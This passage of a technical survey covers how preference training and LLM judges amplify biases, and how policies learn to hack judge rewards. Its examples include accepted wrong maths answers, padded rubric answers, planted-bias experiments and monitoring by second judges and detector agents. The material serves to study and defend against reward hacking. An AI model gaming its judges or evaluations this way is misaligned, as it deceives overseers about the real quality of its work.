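DPO has the same problem. In the 500-pair example, the judge's bonus for length was about 0.49 in log-odds. If DPO with β = 0.1 fitted that judge's choices perfectly, the odds of long answers would rise by a factor of exp(4.9), or about 134, and their share would go from 10% to 94% in one round. The DPO runs described below take several rounds to go that far. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers widens, so only the learning rate and the number of steps limit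 the change.

It is more reliable to estimate the growth from the policy's own answers. The developer counts the feature before and after the first round, giving shares p₀ and p₁, and takes the difference in log-odds:

g = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

If each round adds the same amount, g, to the log-odds, the log-odds after *n* rounds are the original log-odds plus n·g. For example, a rise from 10% to 13% in the first round gives g ≈ 0.30 and a forecast of 33% after five rounds.

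Such a forecast requires counting a lot of answers. With 1,000 answers counted before the round and 1,000 after, the 95% interval for the fifth round runs from about 12% to 63%. With 10,000 each time, it runs from 25% to 42%. Counting that many is practical when a program can detect the feature, such as length or bullet points, but not when a person has to read every answer.

Even a precise estimate of the bonus is reliable only if the bonus stays the same as the policy changes, and it may not. A judge may give higher scores to answers that are somewhat longer than usual but lower scores to answers ten times as long, in which case growth slows by itself. The feature may also lower the judge's rating of an answer's quality, so the net bonus is smaller than a test on matched pairs suggests.

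Rare habits are the hardest to forecast. A habit that appears in one answer in 100,000 and gains 0.5 in log-odds each round needs 19 rounds to reach 10% of answers and only five more to pass 50%. For most of that time, a person reading a few hundred answers between rounds would probably never see it. A habit that never appears stays at zero in this calculation, although a real model can pick up a new one by generalizing from related habits.

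### When the judge changes as well

If the judge is trained between rounds, the bonus changes each round, and with a moving reference the log-odds rise by the sum of all the bonuses divided by β. The last two columns of the table show the results when the bonus grows or shrinks by 20% a round. If it grows, the feature reaches 82% of answers by the fifth round. If it shrinks, the feature reaches 37% by then and can never pass 57.5%, because the bonuses add up to at most five times the first one.

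Restarting the policy does not reset the judge. With the original model as reference, a bonus that grows by 20% a round raises the share in the fifth round to 23.9%, compared with 15.5% for a constant bonus. That is much less than the 82% reached when each round uses the previous round's model as reference, but it will keep rising as long as the judge keeps getting worse.

Whether the bonus grows or shrinks depends on where the judge's training labels come from. If they come from its own verdicts, nothing in the loop pushes the bonus down. If the policy and judge share weights, as in self-rewarding training, the bonus may well grow, since judges tend to favour a familiar style and the policy's style becomes more familiar with each round. That last step is a conjecture that the experiments below don't isolate.

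### Retraining on the answers a judge keeps

Some pipelines generate answers, keep the ones the judge scores highly and train the next model to imitate them, without using a penalty or preference pairs. According to *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), theoretical work by Ferbach and others (2024) showed that choosing which outputs to keep acts as an implicit form of preference optimization, and that repeated retraining moves the model toward answers with high reward. If the reward contains a bias, the same process should move the model toward that bias too.

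A simple case shows why. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, the judge keeps one, and the next model learns to imitate the kept answers exactly. Let *p* be the share of answers with some feature, and let *q* be how often the judge keeps the answer with the feature when only one of the two has it. The next model's share is then

p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

With q = 0.62, a share of 10% becomes 12.2% after one round and about 25% after five. Restarting from the original weights makes no difference in this case, because the kept answers carry the habit into the next model. With q = 0.5, the judge has no preference and the share stays at 10% in every round.

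A second theoretical result predicts that a bias will grow even without a biased judge. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that iterated training must amplify biases already present in a model's prior, and a DPO experiment on length bias that supports it. Roe's group then ran a much wider set of experiments and mostly did not find this amplification.

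### Seven traits over repeated training

Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits and trained each new model on text from the one before it. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares and a tendency to give harmful advice, which they call misalignment. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

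In the first two settings, each new model started from the original weights and learned by imitation. When the models trained on chat answers, traits usually persisted or faded. Some persisted for 20 cycles without getting stronger. In one case, the luck trait grew when the researchers seeded it with 24 examples but dropped almost to zero when they used 26.

Of 270 trials using free-form documents meant to resemble web text, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. There was no amplification in a smaller test in which a single model kept training on its own documents without restarts.

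The rare cases of growth in the chat setting were also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated them from the same seeded model, with new random seeds for every later step, the bias grew in 43 of 170 runs, most of them for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, the bias grew in only one of 170 runs. Growth usually made the text worse too. One model with the luck trait ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

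These results fit the formula for imitation with q = 0.5. Nothing selected among the outputs, so nothing pushed the bias steadily in either direction. "Idempotent" is the right word here, because repeating the operation changes nothing further. We can infer little from these results about pipelines in which a judge does select.

The DPO experiments did apply steady pressure. Roe and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, using four of the traits. The preferred answer always came from the newest model and the rejected one from the original model. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's checkpoint and used it as the reference model.

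Bliss and luck grew strongly, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Luck grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. It also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, so growth didn't require a very old model for contrast.

Restarting each cycle from the original model removed nearly all of the growth in luck and misanthropy, the two traits for which the researchers show results. In the one exception, which used a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, the luck score stopped rising after the second cycle. This roughly matches the pattern in the table above of continued growth with a moving reference and limited change without one.

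But the experiment was designed so that the newest model won every comparison, with no judge choosing the preferred answers. Roe and colleagues describe this as a simplified version of users who consistently prefer the latest model. A training judge with a 62% preference for long answers would apply much weaker pressure, because many of its labels would favour the short answer. The experiment is good evidence that preferences can compound when they always point the same way, but it doesn't show how strong a judge's bias has to be to compound.

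Under continual DPO the text also stayed fairly coherent, so a coherence check could have missed the change. But average sentence length collapsed by the fourth cycle, and a program can track that with almost no computation.

### Length under a real judge

An older experiment did include a judge. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO for three rounds. The first round used existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. In the next two, a fixed reward model labelled pairs of new answers from the latest version of the model. Each round started from the latest checkpoint, which also served as the reference model.

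On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, the starting model's answers had an average length of 1,376, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4's. The average rose to 2,058 after one round and, with no correction for length, to about 5,600 after three. That is a factor of 1.5 in the first round and 2.7 over the next two together. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models, whose judge was changing, length grew by a factor of 1.4 in one round and 1.6 in the next. Neither series is long enough to establish a growth law, but in both, length grew faster than it would have if each round had added the same amount.

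The raw win rate hid the problem, rising from 30.4% after one round of DPO to 57.6% after three. Over the same rounds, the score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.1 to 18.1, and the score on MT-Bench, a third benchmark, fell slightly. Adjusted for length, the three-round model's win rate was 45.5%. (The paper's text gives this figure as 12%, which is probably the gap between the raw and adjusted rates.) The model had still improved by the adjusted measure, but much less than the raw rate suggested.

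Liu and colleagues kept the average near 2,000 by adding a length penalty from the second round on. The original run still shows that a judge whose standard never changes can produce large drift if the reference changes.

### News articles and shrinking groups of users

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues introduced bias through the prompts. They trained models to continue news articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's continuations. To imitate users leaving a service that suits them poorly, they lowered the share of prompts from one political side from 40% to 22% over three generations. A classifier measured the percentage of continuations that leaned right on a balanced set of 1,000 articles, with 50% as neutral.

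For Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share rose from 55.9% to 71.4% when each generation's model was trained from the previous one. When each generation restarted from the base model, the share rose to 64.9%, with almost no increase in the final generation. In control runs that used real articles instead of model-written ones, the figures were 59.8% and 60.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, fell only from 58.2% to 56.5% in the first run, so a developer watching that benchmark would have seen little sign of the 15-point political shift.

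The comparison favours restarts, but the imitation formula doesn't fully explain the result. In runs with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 71% even when the mix of prompts stayed the same, and to 74% when the mix shifted. Training on model-written text was enough to change the model, an effect Roe and colleagues rarely saw. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Roe's group often used a few dozen examples per generation and measured a trait they had planted, while Wang's used 5,000 and measured a lean the model already had. Text quality also fell in Wang's experiment, and a classifier trained on human-written articles may misclassify poor continuations.

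The lean did not grow under DPO. Wang and colleagues built preference pairs using only a program that detects gibberish, and the right-leaning share stayed within two points of its starting value of 63.1%, whether or not they restarted. They attribute this to preference training making biased patterns less preferred. A simpler explanation is that a gibberish detector is unlikely to favour either political side, so the bonus for leaning right was close to zero and did not compound.

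DPO with a moving reference amplifies whatever the preference labels consistently favour. The labels favoured different things in Roe's and Wang's experiments, so their DPO results don't conflict.

Wang and colleagues also measured the gap between a model's accuracy on easy and hard mathematics problems. The gap narrowed over the generations while overall accuracy fell, so the narrowing did not mean the model had improved. Any measure of bias that compares two groups should come with the score for each group.

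### Pooling old data and starting afresh

Wolf and colleagues studied the settings that a developer can change between rounds. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against a reward model that they rebuilt in each of four rounds. In each round, a much larger "gold" reward model labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts in place of human annotators. They then compared the two reward models' scores to see when the policy was exploiting the smaller one's errors.

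The best combination was to train the reward model on all pairs from every round and restart the policy from its original supervised weights. The gap between the two reward models narrowed with each round, though the gains became small after the third. Training the reward model on only the newest pairs, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. In the main comparison, averaging the reward models from several rounds was no better than using the latest one alone, although combining their scores helped more when the reward models were larger.

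Starting each round from the last policy gave the worst results. Those policies exploited the reward model in both the first and second rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. When the data was treated the same way but the policy was restarted each round, it improved every time. Starting partway between the previous starting weights and the trained policy also gave steady improvement, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

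Pooling helps here because the gold model supplies new outside labels in every round. The old pairs keep the reward model accurate on familiar kinds of answers, and the new pairs correct it on answers the policy has just learned to write. If a biased judge supplied all the labels, pooling would produce a larger set with the same bias. The experiment can't reveal errors in the gold model, because that model's scores define success.

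Pooling human-written data with model-written data is meant to dilute the model's own habits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, keeping the original articles and all earlier generations in the training set slowed the political shift but did not stop it. On a second task, which measured a preference for factual over creative answers, models trained on the pooled data stayed close to those trained on real data.

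### Judges that improved while the policy changed

Freezing the judge is not always the right choice, because a fixed judge can become too weak to tell a better answer from a worse one, and the policy then has nothing to learn from it. Two systems from 2026 have reported gains from changing the judge as the policy improves.

Chu and colleagues ran J-Zero for ten rounds. For the first three, the policy improved at about the same pace with a frozen judge as with one that kept training. It then levelled off with the frozen judge, but was still improving at the tenth round with the other. The policy with the frozen judge finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

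Their judge does not learn from its own scores, which is the main difference from self-rewarding training. It learns from pairs of answers, labelled by how the system produced each one. In one kind of pair, the answer from the model trained to answer tasks counts as better than the answer from the model trained to set them. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than one written in one go.

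Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers in both kinds of pair, leaving out ties. Claude agreed with the labels on the first kind 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later. For the second kind, it agreed only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, after which agreement rose to between 70% and 80%. By Claude's assessment, the second kind of pair was therefore mislabeled more often than not for three rounds, and the judge was trained on those pairs.

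The strongest outside evidence for J-Zero comes from its eleven benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The average score rose by 9.5 points for the smaller of the two models tested, and a flattering style can't make a wrong answer correct. The 11.2-point gain on open-ended tasks is weaker evidence because language models score those benchmarks. An answer assembled from several subtasks is probably longer than one written in a single attempt, so the training pairs may also teach the judge to score longer answers higher.

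The researchers also stopped each method's training when its average benchmark score began to fall, and reported the best checkpoint. That rule is sensible, but it depends on the benchmarks, so a pipeline without comparable tests could not use it to decide when to stop.

The second system, VeriFine, relies on human input. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain and plan driving and robot navigation. The training judge scores the reasoning directly from the scene. A second judge, built on human annotations, scores the policy on a fixed set of situations that experts have checked. The researchers treat it as a sign of trouble if progress on the fixed set stalls, or if the training judge's rewards and the second judge's scores change by different amounts.

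When that happens, experts review hard cases from the newest policy and correct the judge's scores. An automated process revises the rubric, and the experts settle any remaining disagreements, sometimes by changing their own earlier scores. Cases from previous rounds stay in the judge's test set so that fixing a new error doesn't bring back an old one.

Each new driving policy started from the same base model with the same training budget. Three rounds of judge revision raised the reasoning score given by the human-based judge from 60.6 to 71.6, and the one that needs no human reference from 68.1 to 83.1. In the first round, both reasoning scores improved but the driving got slightly worse, with the average error of the predicted path rising from 2.139 to 2.177 metres. With the third judge, the error fell to 2.117 metres.

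VeriFine's results support revising a judge with human help but do not show that a judge can correct itself. J-Zero comes closer to showing that, but it used small models and started from an existing reward model. Zhou and colleagues had expert annotations and measured paths to check against, and Chu and colleagues had answer keys. A developer who trains a judge alongside the policy on essays or personal advice has no answer key, and in these two studies the evidence is weakest for open-ended tasks.

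### Choosing the settings

For a pipeline with a fixed judge and no outside labels, the safest choice is to tie every round to the original model and accept that later rounds may add little. Roe and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another. A developer who needs the extra gains from a moving reference can limit the total drift by choosing the number of rounds in advance and raising β in proportion to that number, though β controls real training only loosely. Measuring the policy's distance from the original model after each round, as well as from the last policy, gives a better idea of how far it has moved.

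Restarting the policy does not remove a bias if the next round trains it to imitate the last policy's answers, even on new prompts. Before preference training, the developer can check whether the preferred answers contain more of a feature than the rejected ones. If the difference is consistent and people wouldn't endorse it, the bias will tend to grow from round to round.

If the judge will change, the developer should first decide where its new labels will come from, and should keep at least one measure that neither the judge nor the policy trains on. Saving each version of the judge also helps, because the developer can easily rerun an old version on new answers but may be unable to reconstruct it once the pipeline has overwritten it.

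## Checking the training judge against a second judge

To forecast how a bias will grow, a developer has to know which feature to count. A second judge partly removes that requirement, because it scores the whole answer. The developer sets aside a few hundred prompts that never enter training. At fixed intervals the current policy answers them, and the training judge and a reference judge from another model family both score the same answers. The *judge gap* is the difference between their average scores:

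gap(t) = training judge's average at step t − reference judge's average at step t

If the judges only pick winners, the developer can compare the win rates they give the policy against a fixed baseline.

A second judge is the cheapest check that can run throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge ($0.15 per million input tokens) and checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($3). Sonnet was too expensive to score every training answer, but they could afford to run it on a test set every 20 steps.

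### What moves the gap

Both judges score the same answers, so true quality cancels out when the reference judge's score is subtracted from the training judge's. Apart from a little noise, the remaining gap is the difference between their biases. If one judge adds half a point to every answer, the gap shifts by half a point at every step. A constant bias like this doesn't affect how the gap changes over time, so Yang and colleagues track only those changes and ignore the gap's size.

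If the training judge gives a larger bonus for a particular feature than the reference judge does, the gap between their average scores widens as the feature becomes more common. In the earlier example, the share of answers ending with a list of tips rose from 10% to 57.5% over five rounds. If the training judge adds 1 point for the list on a ten-point scale, the reference judge adds 0.2, and the answers are otherwise no better, the training judge's average rises by 0.475 points and the reference judge's by 0.095. The gap widens by 0.38 points, although neither judge has changed.

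The gap would also widen if the training judge scored lists neutrally and the reference judge marked them down. A widening gap therefore shows that the policy is moving toward something the judges score differently. The training judge is more likely to be wrong, because training reinforces whatever raises its score, including outputs it scores too high by mistake. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule out a reference judge whose errors change with the policy.

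Differences in scale can mislead too. If answers improve and the training judge's scores rise by 20 points while a stricter reference judge's scores rise by only 10, the gap widens by 10 points without any reward hacking. It is much stronger evidence of reward hacking if the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, because neither a constant offset nor a stricter scale can make the scores for the same improvement move in opposite directions.

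Using the same prompts at every check reduces noise. If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, on a 100-point scale, then with 300 prompts the average change has a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points. The gaps in the experiments below widened by much more.

### School mathematics against frozen judges

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can use them to measure how far a judge's scores depart from the truth. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A frozen judge read each problem and solution without seeing the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right served as the reward. Wang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces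 those that score above the group's average.

Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, using eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one, the smaller policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge for 150 steps. The share of held-out answers the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The table shows results for all seven judges that Wang paired with that policy. The policy's accuracy started at 0.33 in every case.

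| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
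| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

AUC measures how well a judge separates right from wrong. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *fooled fraction* measures the depth of the hacking:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

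For example, the Qwen 3B judge accepted 26.5% of the policy's wrong answers at the start of training and 86% late in training. That increase is about 81% of the largest increase possible.

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang logged it, while average accuracy rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the 12. To test whether the judges' rewards were the cause, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so for that policy the judges' rewards were responsible for the lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 0.022 (interval −0.015 to 0.059), so it may not have been able to improve within 150 steps under any reward, and its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence against the judges. Its decline under the judges is stronger evidence, because its accuracy was still 0.32 after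 150 steps with the reward for correct answers, compared with 0.25 under the Qwen 3B judge and 0.02 under the worst judge.

The training logs would have given a false impression of progress. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the answers sampled during training became more accurate for a while. Sampling is partly random, and training made the policy produce its most likely answer more consistently. When Wang took the most likely answer each time, accuracy had barely changed. After 50 steps against the Qwen 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 0.23 on random samples but by only 0.035 on its most likely answers. A developer who has an answer key should therefore also measure accuracy on the most likely answers.

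### Better judges and the depth of the hacking

Judges with a higher initial AUC were generally harder to fool. Over the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's initial AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was also harder to fool. But initial AUC predicted the fooled fraction only loosely. Qwen 3B and Llama 8B began with almost the same AUC, and their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67. Even the best judge in the table accepted 47% of the policy's wrong answers late in training.

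Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC, using a written rule to choose whichever of eight statistics computed before training best fitted the first eight combinations. On three new judges, the chosen statistic's predictions of the fooled fraction were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.10 for AUC. Three judges are too few to rank the two predictors, but the result gives no reason to replace AUC with a more elaborate predictor.

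According to one theory, hacking speeds up as the policy's ability approaches or passes the judge's. Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance were evidence against it. In one, the Qwen 3B judge scored the smaller policy and Qwen 7B scored the larger one. The 3B judge had the bigger advantage over its policy, yet its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with 12 combinations. Only one combination used a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the model they train.

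No obvious trick explained why the judges accepted wrong answers. An AI agent classified 220 of the accepted answers that the automatic marking counted as wrong, and the first error was usually a wrong plan (127) or a slip in arithmetic (54). Qwen 7B accepted one answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In nearly every combination, accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones, so a program that tracked length would not have detected the problem.

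A judge from another model family would have caught much of this. Wang had Llama 3.2 3B judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Llama had not been used to train the policies that wrote them. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it more, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. A policy trained against a better judge may have to write mistakes that are more convincing to other judges too, which would make a second judge less useful when the first is good. Wang also cites Chenyu Zhou's 2026 study of models judging themselves, in which the errors did transfer across judge families.

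The experiment used one task and one prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, and the judges answered without reasoning first. Each combination had two to four runs. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results. The direction of the main finding is clear in every row of the table, but the size of the effect may be quite different for large models and judges that reason.

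### Counting the credits that a second judge rejects

A rubric makes the comparison more precise because both judges give a verdict on each criterion. Yang and colleagues track the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and the reference judge rejects. If all criteria carry equal weight, the judge gap equals this share minus the share that only the reference judge marks as satisfied. The second share was at most 3.1% in their experiments, so nearly the whole gap came from the training judge being too generous.

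The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GRPO and tested them on separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the reference judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600, when every answer was hitting the length limit. Many late answers were mostly headers and placeholder lists.

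Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their *exploitation rate* looks only at criteria that the training judge credits at the current check but did not credit at the previous one, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

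If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 40, the rate is 40%. Because rejection must be unanimous, credit that even one panel member accepts does not raise the rate.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on the medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical results also appeared on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

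The exploitation rate can rise because real improvement has slowed, even if exploitation hasn't increased. Suppose the policy gains 60 deserved credits and 40 undeserved ones in one interval, then 20 deserved and 40 undeserved in a later one. The rate climbs from 40% to 67%, although the number of undeserved credits is the same. Plotting the number of rejected credits next to the rate shows whether exploitation has also increased. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, more exploitation and slower improvement probably both raised the rate, since exploitation grew while the reference score levelled off.

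Mahmoud and colleagues also used a language model to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the training judge had given credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35% it had assumed something that the answer never stated, and in 29% it had matched the topic instead of the precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger model used as the reference judge may therefore make the same kinds of mistake as the training judge, but less often.

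### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models are expensive to run on every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a second measure that needs no judge. At each check, the policy answers 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions, ten times per prompt. They then compute how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric and without it:

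self-internalization gap = average of [ log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it ]

The average is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers while it could see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric. This works as a target because following a visible rubric is much easier than learning to satisfy it without seeing it. The panel judged that even the untrained model satisfied about 75% of the medical rubric when it could see the criteria, more than any trained version did without them.

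Within each of the four main runs, the self-internalization gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, the training score didn't show when the panel's score peaked, because it kept rising until the end of the run or very near it. For policies of three sizes trained on medical questions, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

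A developer can't recognize a peak until later values are lower, so the warning comes at least one check after the best point. The self-internalization gap also uses the rubric as its definition of a good answer. If the rubric rewards padding, the policy will pad its answers when shown the rubric, and the gap will move toward zero as the policy learns to pad without it.

### Dating the start of reward hacking

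In real training nobody knows when hacking began, so it is hard to say how early a check detected it. Wang and colleagues, who ran the self-praise experiment described earlier, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their training reward was an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or a particular format. They dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which two measures had both crossed their thresholds: the average difference between the full reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

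Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, and never began in the other two. The policy seldom produced the features involved in those two on its own, so training may have had too few chances to reward them. A large bias in a judge can therefore stay harmless for hundreds of steps, and a flat judge gap early in training is weak evidence that the judge is sound.

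Hacking began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers. On health questions, hacking began at step 68 for blessings, which had a ratio of 1.02, and at step 460 for self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.57. Hacking also began earlier for biases with higher ratios on each of the other datasets, though each dataset had only three biases. This pattern is plausible because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever usually comes with them.

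Once hacking began, the planted feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. A developer who compares the judges every 20 or 25 steps would see this change in progress, but one who compares them every few hundred steps could find that the policy has already changed completely.

The same researchers built an AI agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the ordinary judge's separate score or the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, then narrows down when that shortcut spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs in which it occurred, and its estimates of when the shortcut spread were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error, 82 steps, was for a format that spread gradually. Two simpler monitors that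 examined one step at a time each missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

Such an agent can help explain a widening gap, or search old logs when nobody kept a reference score. It looks back over a run, so it can give an accurate date without giving an early warning. All six of these runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted bias, which is easier to spot than several natural ones mixed together.

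### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The training judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

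On average, dropout does not change which answers training favours. It adds noise, and the noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion. If each criterion has a probability *f* of removal, and criterion *k* contributes cₖ to an answer's advantage over its group, then before GRPO rescales the scores

mean advantage = (1 − f) · Σ cₖ

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ cₖ²

Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 1 and f is 0.5. The variance is 0.25 for the answer that gets all of its advantage from one criterion, and 0.025 for the answer that gets 0.1 from each of ten criteria. A template that satisfies only "well organized" therefore earns a much less dependable reward than an answer that is a little better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

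For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria gave these reference scores:

| Test | Training | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | Half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | Full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | Half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The overclaim fraction fell as well, from 40.4% to 37.2% on the medical test and from 37.3% to 29.5% on the science test. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none. Removing half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's results on the medical test. Each setting had one training run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

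Rubric Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On the science test, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The full-rubric run at its peak also scored higher than the dropout run late in training, by about 1 point on the medical test and 10 on the science test. Picking the highest of many noisy scores slightly overstates the peak, but stopping training when the reference score starts to fall still appears to help more than dropout. A pipeline can use both methods.

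Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit, which improved the reference score further on both tests and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because it put the most pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

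### When both judges apply a bad rubric

A better judge applies the rubric more accurately, including the rubric's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with a version they had trained on medical questions using their strong judge. Given the rubric, their three reference judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%.

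On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can easily list ten facts that an answer should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add. Over training, the model met many more of the criteria that rewarded content and slightly fewer of those that required avoiding errors or unwanted material.

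Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger training judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions and reduced it by more on science questions. When the reference judges compared answers without a rubric, they still preferred the original model in both subjects. That preference has its own bias, because the instructions told the judges to count false claims and to score long, error-prone lists below short, accurate answers. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it makes a preference for the shorter answers less surprising.

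A developer can run the reference judge both with and without the rubric. If the two verdicts move apart during training, the rubric probably omits something. This inexpensive check detects a problem that comparing the training judge with the reference judge misses, because two good judges with the same rubric will agree.

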